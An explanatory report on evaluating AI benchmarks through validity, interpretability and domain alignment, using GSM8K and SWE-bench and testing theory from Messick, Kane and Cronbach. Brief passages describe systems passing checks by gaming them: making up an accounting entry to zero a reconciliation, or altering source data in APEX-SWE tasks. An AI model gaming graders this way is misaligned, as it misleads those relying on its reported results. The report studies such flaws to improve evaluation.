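# Judging AI benchmarks by validity, interpretability and domain alignment

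## What a benchmark score is and what the three criteria ask of it

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a grading rule, used to score and compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, medical exam questions or bugs to fix in real software. A system attempts each task, a grader decides which attempts are correct, and the result is usually a percentage. AI companies publish these percentages when they release a model, and buyers look at them when they choose one. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool that is useful to organisations short of time or expertise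 but not sufficient for every evaluation purpose.

A benchmark score is only a count of the tasks a system completed. When someone concludes from it that the system can reason, or can fix their bugs, three criteria help to judge whether that conclusion is justified. Validity concerns the evidence for the conclusion, interpretability concerns whether a reader can tell what the number means, and domain alignment concerns how well the benchmark matches the real work of a field.

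### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a good example because it is so simple. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 6. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), divides GSM8K into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, which together support a claim. A slightly finer division makes faults easier to locate.

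| Part | What it is | In GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | The ability or property the benchmark claims to measure | Multi-step mathematical reasoning |
| Items | The individual tasks or questions | 1,000 test problems |
| Harness | The software around the model: its tools, instructions, time limits and number of attempts | A calculator or none, one guess or many |
| Grader | Whatever decides if an answer counts as correct | An answer key, which the final answer must match exactly |
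| Metric | The rule that turns those verdicts into a score | Percentage of problems solved |
| Claim | What somebody concludes from the score | "This model can reason mathematically" |

People tend to overlook the harness. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because the models kept making arithmetic mistakes. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, included GSM8K without a calculator, so its models had to do the arithmetic themselves. Both sets of results are called GSM8K scores, but only the second fully tests arithmetic. The number of attempts matters at least as much. Cobbe and colleagues write test@N for the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in N guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each guess, and the guesses are independent, it should score about 5% at test@1 and about 99% at test@100,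 since 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99.

A benchmark counts an answer as correct if the grader accepts it, and the grader can be wrong. GSM8K's grader checks only the final number, so it passes a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that such false positives happen. A grader can also reject a right answer, which is a false negative, and one of the three sample problems that introduce the dataset would cause this. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 and one drinks 5. The correct number left over is 36 − 22 = 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the sodas drunk and gets 11, so the grader would mark 14 wrong. One bad item barely changes a percentage score, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors.

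Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are less comfortable interpreting the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two. This broader claim needs much more evidence, even though the score is the same.

### Validity, interpretability and domain alignment

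Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. It is a property of that interpretation, not of the benchmark alone, a view that *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. Strictly speaking, anyone who calls GSM8K valid must also say what it is valid for. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) raises the same issue about problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, questioning whether they cover enough of what people mean by reasoning. Evidence for validity can include expert judgement of the test items and how well scores predict later performance.

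Interpretability here means how well a reader can tell what a score means and what decision it supports. A reader who sees "62" needs to know the scale, what a person or a random guesser would score, and how much the result would vary if the test were run again. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief, recommends presenting results as inputs to a decision and not as absolutes. In most writing on AI, interpretability refers to research that tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network, but a reader can understand a benchmark score without such an explanation.

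Domain alignment is how closely a benchmark's tasks, conditions and standards match the real work of a field. The same task can be a different job under different conditions. Hua and colleagues give the example of writing a grant review. Working from documents that somebody has already selected differs from searching an entire archive first, because much of the judgement goes into the selection. In AI, "alignment" usually refers to whether a system behaves in accordance with human values, and Bean and colleagues use it that way when they count harmlessness benchmarks as alignment benchmarks. Domain alignment is closer to what school examiners mean by the term, which is the fit between an exam and the curriculum.

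Each criterion can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an accounting firm builds a benchmark from 200 real month-end reconciliations. It gives each system the software its accountants use, and it publishes the share of accounts each system reconciles next to the share its own staff reconcile. But the grader checks only that the final difference is zero, so a system can pass by making up an entry to cover the difference. The benchmark is aligned with its domain and its score is easy to interpret, but it lacks validity because a high score doesn't show that a system can reconcile accounts. A real benchmark of software work, APEX-SWE, has a similar flaw. Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 of its public Integration tasks and found 13 in which a system could alter the source data and still pass every test.

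A benchmark can be valid and aligned with its domain but still fail on interpretability. Suppose a hospital group tests systems on translating discharge letters. Bilingual doctors mark every error by severity, and a follow-up study confirms that patients misunderstand less when translations score better. The group then publishes a single score for each system, without disclosing the formula, a margin of error or a result for human translators. A clinic cannot tell whether a system that scores 61.3 is good enough to use, or whether it is really better than one that scores 59.8.

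A library might ask AI systems to sort 500 paper catalogue cards by its old filing rules. The answer key is correct, the score is the percentage of cards put in the right place, and trained clerks score 97%. The score is good evidence of skill at filing cards and is easy to interpret. But the library put its catalogue online decades ago and nobody files cards there any more, so the benchmark has no domain alignment.

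The last case could also count as a validity problem. If someone claimed that the card-sorting score showed a system's usefulness to librarians, the mismatch between the tasks and librarians' work would undermine the claim. The criteria overlap here, but they still seem worth separating because each problem needs a different fix. The accounting firm needs a better grader, the hospital group needs to publish more about its figure, and the library needs different tasks.

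### Where the criteria come from

The concept of validity comes from educational and psychological testing, where examiners must infer things they cannot observe, such as reading ability or personality, from a person's answers. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have jointly published the field's rulebook, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, since 1966.

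*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a framework for assessing AI benchmarks, drew on benchmarking practice in transistor hardware, environmental quality and bioinformatics. In bioinformatics, the concern was that non-specialists cannot easily tell the many available tools apart, so they depend on scores they can understand. Researchers in environmental quality held that a benchmark should never be the basis of a final decision, and they considered a misleading benchmark the worst case. Several of the works also recommended test conditions that resemble practical use, which this report calls domain alignment.

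The remaining source is complaints from software engineers. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, Google engineer Satish Chandra argues that HumanEval, for some years a standard test of code generation, consists mainly of coding puzzles unlike anyone's daily work, except perhaps that of people preparing for job interviews. He suspects that machine-learning researchers like large, automatically scored benchmarks because these give them a number to improve, while engineers who build products want something close to a particular use, even if the test is small and awkward to run. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, adds in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that most coding benchmarks spell out at length what the program must do, whereas users tend to write short, informal requests and expect an agent to work out the rest, such as the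 project's conventions.

Chandra proposes five questions for any coding benchmark:

1. Does it represent the software engineering work that people want AI to help with, in its complexity and diversity?
2. Does it leave headroom, or do current systems already get nearly everything right?
3. Is there contamination, meaning that a model has met the answers in training and may have memorised them?
4. Can a team run it repeatedly without much trouble or expense?
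5. Is the scoring robust enough to tell good answers from bad ones?

Chandra thinks most benchmarks fail at least one of the questions on his list. The question about representing the work concerns domain alignment, while those about contamination and scoring concern validity. Headroom affects what a reader can learn from a comparison, since systems that all score near the ceiling look alike. Cost is a practical matter outside the three criteria. The list has no question about whether an outsider could understand the score. That is understandable, since Chandra writes mainly for teams that run their own tests during product development, but a buyer who sees the score in a sales presentation is less able to interpret it.

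### The running example: SWE-bench

SWE-bench did more than any other benchmark to move the testing of AI coders from puzzles to real projects. It is built from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. Users of a project report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". Someone then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers accept ("merge") or send back. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the human change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items.

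For each item the model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix, on average some 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. One item comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites, which wrongly accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The gold patch, the human-written change that originally resolved the issue, altered the end of a text pattern in two places. (This is shorter than usual: gold patches average about 33 lines.)

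OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. For the Django item, such a test might submit a username with a line break at the end and check that it is rejected. Tests in the second group passed before the human fix and must still pass, to check that the patch has broken nothing else. The median item has 51 of these. If any test in either group fails, the item counts as unresolved. A patch that differs from the gold patch can earn full credit if it passes the tests. The metric is the percentage of items resolved.

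The harness also makes a large difference here. The codebases were too long for the models of 2023 to read whole, so Jimenez and colleagues used a text-search program to choose which files the model would read. With this setup, Claude 2, the best model in their main comparison, resolved 1.96% of the items. It resolved 4.8% when they gave it the files that the gold patch had edited, and 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the lines around the edit. Today's systems mostly work as agents that search the code and run programs on their own, so their harnesses are even more elaborate.

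SWE-bench has had many successors, some of them direct revisions and others new benchmarks in the same line:

- SWE-bench Lite, from Jimenez and colleagues themselves, keeps 300 of the more self-contained items, with a focus on bug fixes.
- SWE-bench Verified (2024) holds the 500 items that survived when three experts apiece reviewed 1,699 of the originals; OpenAI, which organised the review, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination.
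- SWE-bench Multimodal (2024), one of several variants that *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists, extends the idea to visual software.
- SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages other than Python, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026).
- SWE-bench-Live, which Chandra cites, uses issues from after the models' training cutoffs.
- SWE-Bench Pro, by Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 longer problems from 41 projects, some of them not public; OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.
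- *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but an average attempt runs to 27 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
- FrontierCode 2.0 has open-source maintainers write the tasks and the grading criteria, and Cognition designed it to test whether a change is fit to merge.
- ExpertCrowd-SWE, by Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, has 100 change requests by practising engineers, across 87 projects and 11 languages, and gives partial credit.

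Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides, decides that the model can handle a bug-triage rotation, and reorganises a team around it. That conclusion would be shaky even with perfect tests and no contamination. Triage means deciding which incoming reports are real, which are urgent and who should deal with them, but somebody has already judged every issue in SWE-bench worth fixing, and fixed it. Hua and colleagues point out that the items also stop before code review and deployment. The 70% therefore covers only part of the work between triage and code review.

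## Stating what the score is supposed to show

The engineering director who based a bug triage plan on "70% on SWE-bench Verified" never wrote down what the score was supposed to show, so nobody could ask what evidence that conclusion needed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts a four-step procedure from educational testing. An evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The evaluator then repeats the steps with the narrowed conclusion.

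A written claim also matters because the same results fit many descriptions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is both green and "grue", an invented word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. An emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue. Likewise, a model that passes a set of coding items might be good at fixing software, at fixing small bugs in famous Python projects, or at fixing bugs whose reports hint at the answer. These descriptions could all fit every scored item and still lead to different predictions about a company's private Java code. More items of the same kind may not show which one is right, so the evaluator has to say which description the conclusion relies on.

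### Four claims from one score

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, with hidden tests as the grader. People might conclude any of the following:

1. It solved 400 of these items.
2. It would solve about 80% of other issues from the same projects.
3. It can resolve open-source issues in general.
4. It is useful to an engineering team.

The list roughly follows the four inferences in the measurement theorist Michael Kane's account of validity. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to that account, names them scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

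**It solved these items.** This claim goes beyond the record, which is only that 400 patches passed the tests. To support it, somebody has to check that the tests accept right answers and reject wrong ones, for instance by reading a sample of patches that passed and a sample that failed. The evaluator also needs to know that the harness didn't leave the gold patch where the model could find it.

**It would solve others from the same projects.** Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this step as a problem in statistical estimation. Write *f* for the model, *xᵢ* for an item, *yᵢ* for the correct result and ℓ for a rule that gives an error of 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. The benchmark yields the empirical error, the average over its *n* items:

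R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = 100/500 = 0.20

The claim concerns the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over the whole population from which the benchmark items came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify estimating it from the average error on those items. The items must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient, but they give a larger margin of error.

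Coding benchmarks can violate these conditions. A model that trained on an issue's fix is not independent of that issue. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a model whose developers used the score to choose between versions. Several issues from one project may involve the same few files, so 500 issues can provide less information than 500 independent ones. If this benchmark, like SWE-bench, kept only issues whose fix also changed the tests, then "other issues from the same projects" covers only issues that would pass that filter. The most direct further evidence would be the model's score on new issues from the same 12 projects, chosen by the same rule and dated after the model's training.

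The claim that a model can resolve open-source issues in general needs results from projects that differ in ways likely to matter, such as programming language, size, age and the quality of the bug reports. Another thousand issues from the same projects would add little support. The claim also requires a definition of what counts as resolving an issue. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify the same two requirements for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Researchers who treat ImageNet scores as progress in image classification must extrapolate to other sets of images and connect those results to the broader idea of image classification.

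**It is useful to an engineering team.** Reynolds separates the model's benchmark responses, the output of a product built on the model, the work after people have reviewed it, and the consequences of using it. The score records only the benchmark responses, so this claim needs new evidence from the tool the team would actually use, on the team's own code, with the time spent on review and repair counted against the tool.

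It is tempting to collect a study for each step and add them up. Reynolds argues that this can fail even if every study is sound, and writes the point as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr(C) means that the evidence for an inference C is good enough for its declared use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂. Good evidence for each inference does not guarantee good evidence for the sequence. For example, one study might show that a model fixes bugs in open-source Python, and a company trial might show that engineers close tickets faster with an assistant built on that model. Together, the studies do not show that a model with a higher benchmark score would help engineers close tickets even faster, because the trial would have had the same result if nobody had run the benchmark. Reynolds gives a real example from law. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free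 of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) tries to quantify such losses. If a test of AI agents loses 30% of its valid signal when someone generates the tasks, 20% when software simulates the users, and 25% when a grader judges the results, then at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban calls this a heuristic and not a theorem, and could not estimate the grading factor for any of the benchmarks in the paper. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the stages form a single chain, which Reynolds thinks people should check. The calculation is mainly useful as a warning that several tolerable losses can combine into a serious one.

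### Kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists have names for the kinds of evidence that can support a claim about a score. The definitions below follow Bean and colleagues and *Measurement to Meaning*; the coding examples are invented.

| Kind | Question | Example in coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Does the test look like a test of the ability? | An engineer skims the items and sees real bug reports, not riddles |
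| Content | Do the items cover all the important parts of the ability? | A benchmark of "software maintenance" has upgrades and refactoring as well as bug fixes |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted outside standard? | Models with higher scores also get better marks from senior engineers |
| Predictive | Do scores forecast a later result? (A form of criterion evidence) | Scores in March forecast whose pull requests maintainers merge by June |
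| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same ability? | The benchmark ranks models much as a separate bug-fixing benchmark does |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from measures of other abilities? | Scores do not simply follow a test of how well models remember famous codebases |
| Ecological | Do the tasks and conditions resemble the real setting? | The model gets a short, informal request and the project's usual tools |

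Face evidence is the easiest to get and the weakest, since a benchmark can look right and still have a broken grader. Content evidence takes more work, but an evaluator can often get it by counting the questions on each topic. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. It found that hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while no question covered self-replication or evading human oversight. Anyone using those benchmarks as a general check on risk would have no evidence about either.

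Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a test can mismeasure its construct. It can be too narrow, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or its scores can depend on things outside the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. This variance can make a test too hard, as when a history exam requires unusually good reading, or too easy, as when the wording gives away the answer. Similarly, a coding benchmark is too hard if it fails good fixes because of an unusual output format, and too easy if its issue reports contain the fix.

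What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, working out what a muddled bug report means is arguably irrelevant to a claim about programming skill but clearly relevant to a claim about resolving issues. The items and scores could be identical in both cases, so an evaluator cannot list a benchmark's faults until somebody has written the claim.

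### Is validity one thing or several?

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to specify what people should investigate before they publish a test. It distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Concurrent validity rests on a criterion measured at about the same time as the test. Construct validity was the new idea, and two committee members explained it in a 1955 paper. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) separates the types by what the tester cares about. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks cares only about the job performance that the score may predict, so predictive validity matters. A tester who has applicants do typical pieces of the work cares about the behaviour in the test, so content validity matters. Construct validity becomes important when the tester is interested in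 an underlying trait and has no fully adequate outside measure of it.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester wants only to predict sweating, that correlation and a description of the experiment are enough. If the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and the tester needs more evidence. It would help if the scores also correlated with an established anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations among constructs and observable results a nomological network, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. In their summary, testers validate only "a principle for making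 inferences", not the test itself.

Cronbach and Meehl did not rank construct validity above the other types of validity, but forty years later Messick argued that it includes them. In his view, evidence about a test's content, or about how well it predicts something, matters because it helps establish what the scores mean. For convenience, he distinguishes six aspects of validity (content, substantive, structural, generalisability, external and consequential), but no single aspect is sufficient or indispensable. The consequential aspect was the most contentious addition because it covers the social effects of using a test. Messick counts harmful effects against a test's validity only when they result from bad measurement, as when a company rejects a good model because faulty tests failed its patches. If a company cuts jobs because a sound benchmark correctly showed that a model could do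 the work, the cuts are a matter of policy and don't make the benchmark less valid.

According to *Measurement to Meaning*, Lissitz and Samuelsen objected to the unified view in 2007, arguing that treating all validity as construct validity hides real differences between the uses of tests and undervalues tests that are simply useful. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) returned to the simpler idea that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. This is a demanding standard for AI, since nobody has shown that "skill at fixing software" is a single attribute of a model rather than a loose collection of habits. Freiesleben and Zezulka see no need to choose between this account and Kane's, because they take Borsboom and colleagues to be describing what validity is, and Kane to be describing how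 somebody could come to know about it. Kane's question is more pressing for someone with a benchmark score to interpret.

### From an existing score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* sides with Lissitz and Samuelsen, for a practical reason. If the kinds of validity stay separate, an evaluator can work out which ones a particular claim depends on. The procedure suits somebody who already has a score and wants to know what it supports:

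1. Write the claim, and decide whether it concerns a criterion (something that people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a certain textbook) or a construct (something they can't, such as mathematical reasoning).
2. Check whether the claim concerns the same thing that the benchmark measured.
3. If it concerns something else, decide whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct in between.
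4. Collect the kinds of evidence that those answers call for, and restrict the claim if the evidence falls short.

Every claim needs evidence about content and about what *Measurement to Meaning* calls external validity, which is whether the result holds in the settings where people will rely on it. A claim about solving other issues of the same kind needs little else. A claim that a certain company's reviewers will merge the model's changes concerns a different criterion, so the most important evidence is whether benchmark scores predict merges there. Without that data, the evaluator has to rely on a construct, arguing that the score reflects skill at fixing software and that this skill leads to merged changes. That argument requires a reasonably good nomological network, meaning an account of how constructs relate to each other and to what can be observed. *Measurement to Meaning* concedes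 that AI evaluation mostly lacks one.

*Measurement to Meaning* uses GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts, as its worked example. The claim that a model can answer such questions is fairly safe, although they may neglect some subfields. The claim that it can answer graduate-level science questions in general is broader. Human experts' scores provide a standard for comparison, but the GPQA paper has no evidence that a model's accuracy predicts its results elsewhere, such as on real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning needs every kind of evidence, and most of it is missing. The GPQA paper does not compare GPQA with other tests of reasoning, and a high score might come from knowledge or memorisation. *Measurement to Meaning* also reproduces a results table in which a developer makes this kind of broad claim, using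 GPQA to represent graduate-level reasoning and SWE-bench to represent "agentic coding".

*Measurement to Meaning* separates the decision about how much evidence is enough from the procedure itself. The people involved agree in advance how much risk they will accept, require more evidence where mistakes would do more harm, and publish their reasons. The same score and claim could therefore justify using a model for puzzle games but not for medical triage. The paper's ratings of the GPQA claims are subjective, as it acknowledges, and two careful readers might well disagree about them.

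### From an intended use to a benchmark

Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, or ECBD, starts at the other end, with people who have not yet built the benchmark. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted it from a method for designing school tests. The designers first state what kind of system they will test, who will use the results, and how those users should interpret them. They then work through five modules, which look like this for a benchmark such as SWE-bench:

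- **Capability:** the designers define the abilities they want to measure and explain why these suit the intended use. If the ability is "resolving issues", they must say whether that includes writing code that others can maintain.
- **Content:** they choose a pool of items and explain how each one brings out evidence of the ability.
- **Adaptation:** they fix the conditions of the test, including instructions, examples and tools, so that these don't put some models at a disadvantage.
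- **Assembly:** they decide which items from the pool to use and whether those are enough. The selection of items for SWE-bench Lite was one such decision.
- **Evidence:** they decide how to turn each response into a result, such as pass or fail, and how to combine the results into a score.

Designers must describe, justify and support their choice in every module. For example, they might describe a choice by writing "We grade patches with the project's own tests" and justify it by adding "Maintainers rely on those tests to catch bad changes." They could support it with a study in which maintainers read a sample of passing patches and agreed that they were correct. Liu and colleagues provide a 20-question worksheet for the whole process, which outsiders can also fill in for an existing benchmark.

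They did so for three language benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users; SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks; and HELM, the broad comparison that included GSM8K without a calculator. The papers justified few of the many choices they described. SuperGLUE was meant to measure general language understanding and included a dataset for "causal reasoning", but its paper did not define that term or explain how the two were related. HELM reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, although BoolQ was not designed for that. HELM's developers also capped each dataset at 1,000 test items without explaining how they picked them. They left users to interpret the results, which makes it hard to say what interpretations would be valid.

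Liu and colleagues examined only three benchmarks, and they read the papers that introduced them but not the websites or code. They also acknowledge that the full process takes substantial resources and that people might treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Still, the distinction between describing a choice and supporting it is easy to apply, and much of the documentation for coding benchmarks only describes choices.

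### What 445 benchmarks offered as evidence

Bean and colleagues looked for the same weaknesses on a much larger scale. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for machine learning and 2020 to 2024 for language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini screened their titles and abstracts and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut these to 445. In a check on 50 articles, the model kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept and wrongly kept two others.

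One reviewer read each article and answered a list of questions about what the benchmark measured, with what tasks and metric, and what its authors concluded. A second reviewer converted the answers into standard categories. To test the method, pairs of reviewers independently coded a random 46 articles. Bean and colleagues report their agreement as a Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

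κ = (Pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which the two reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. On the yes/no question of whether an article reported human performance, reviewers agreed 80.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.805 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.61. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

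The average conceals a large spread. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a task looked like a plausible test of its construct (0.927), which is face validity. They agreed much less on whether a definition was contested (0.317), whether the authors had assessed their own benchmark's validity (0.305) and how realistic the tasks were (0.146). On whether an article defined its construct at all, they did little better than luck (0.073). Several of the best-known findings rest on these questions:

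- **Definitions:** 78.2% of the articles defined what they measured, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The appendix counts 225 contested definitions against 203 agreed ones, which would put the share slightly above half, so "about half" is as precise as anyone should be.
- **Tasks:** fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. In 27.0%, at least some items came from whatever data was easiest to get.
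- **Statistics:** only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- **Validity:** 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. This is a generous count, since it includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

Bean and colleagues report in their appendix that 31.2% of articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is directly relevant to claims of usefulness. But most of these were 119 articles whose benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, such as comparing a medical exam score with support for doctors in practice.

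Their eight recommendations, in brief:

1. Define the construct, including what it leaves out.
2. Measure nothing else. If answers need a special format, test separately whether models can produce it.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task. Problems from an exam that bans calculators, for example, have conveniently small numbers and say little about arithmetic with large ones.
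4. If the benchmark reuses older data, report the weaknesses of that data and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to see if models fail for reasons unrelated to the construct.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the construct.

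Bean and colleagues also offer these as an interactive checklist. They do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every item and suggest that authors explain any items they skip.

The review is limited as a guide to coding benchmarks. Only 5.7% of the benchmarks it covered, or about 25, concerned code generation. Its articles all come from conferences, which excludes benchmarks that companies released on their own, and they end in 2024, too early to include SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Marathon or FrontierCode 2.0. There is some newer evidence that reporting remains patchy. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, published from 2022 to 2026, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. But Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular failures, so the proportion does not describe the field as a whole.

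### Does a useful test need a definition?

A practical engineer might find all this excessive, arguing that if models that score higher on some benchmark reliably produce more changes that the team merges, it doesn't matter whether the benchmark measures "reasoning", "coding ability" or nothing with a name. Lissitz and Samuelsen defend roughly this position. In *Measurement to Meaning*'s version of it, if scores on mathematical olympiad problems predict scores on college linear algebra, people may use them for that prediction even while they argue about what mathematical reasoning is.

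For that use, the engineer is right. Cronbach and Meehl's employer doesn't need a theory of blocks. Cronbach and Meehl also show that a useful measure can come before a good definition. Requiring an agreed definition first would have ruled out the thermometer. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold, found that a column of mercury agreed with it and gave steadier readings, and only later had a theory of heat to explain why.

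However, the engineer's argument depends on having the prediction, and few benchmark papers supply one. The 23 articles that compared their results with a more realistic setting are about 5% of Bean and colleagues' sample. A team can do without a definition of coding ability if it has tracked merges against scores, but not if it has only read the leaderboard.

The prediction also covers only the conditions in which it was tested. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor usually must forecast behaviour in new situations, where the correlation is unknown, and so must rely on a broader construct such as anxiety. An engineering team faces the same problem when it changes programming language, moves from bug fixes to new features, or adopts a model that works very differently from those in its records. It then needs some idea of why the scores predicted merges. It should also ask whether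 merges were a good standard, since a hurried reviewer may merge poor code.

*Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), a reply to Lissitz and Samuelsen, proposes a sensible compromise. Test developers may interpret a score narrowly, as showing only how well someone performs a certain kind of task, but they should then label the test accordingly and not draw broader conclusions from it. Under that rule, a benchmark could be called "passing hidden tests on issues from 12 Python projects". Its developers would not need a theory of software engineering, but vendors could not present its scores as proof of software engineering ability.

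## Checking the tasks and the grader

A score means little unless the tests are sound and the model worked out its answers instead of remembering or finding them, even if the score has a modest label such as "passing hidden tests on issues from 12 Python projects". An auditor can check most of this by reading bug reports, tests and patches. SWE-bench's Django item about usernames that end in a line break shows how an audit might go.

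1. Draw a sample of items. A random sample gives an estimate of how common faults are in the whole benchmark. If 10% of items have a fault, the chance that 50 random items contain none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A sample of items that models often fail will turn up more faults, but the fault rate in that sample does not apply to the rest.
2. Run each gold patch through the grader. If the official answer fails, something is wrong with the item or with the auditor's own set-up.
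3. Read the prompt against the tests. The auditor lists everything the tests require and asks whether an engineer could learn it from the issue or the surrounding code. For the Django item, it would be unfair for the tests to require a new function with a particular name.
4. Write a correct but unusual patch and a lazy wrong one. Django has two username patterns, one for plain ASCII letters and one for Unicode. An unusual patch could leave both alone and reject any username containing a line break before the patterns run. A lazy patch could repair only one pattern. The grader should pass the first and fail the second.
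5. Ask several engineers to judge each item independently, before they see each other's verdicts.
6. Test for contamination, for example by asking a model to recite the gold patch from the item's ID alone.
7. Read transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and which commands it ran, to see how it reached its answers.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 items from SWE-bench Verified. It chose items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the sample was not random. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

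In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, they were too wide, checking for behaviour that wasn't in the description. The remaining seven had assorted problems.

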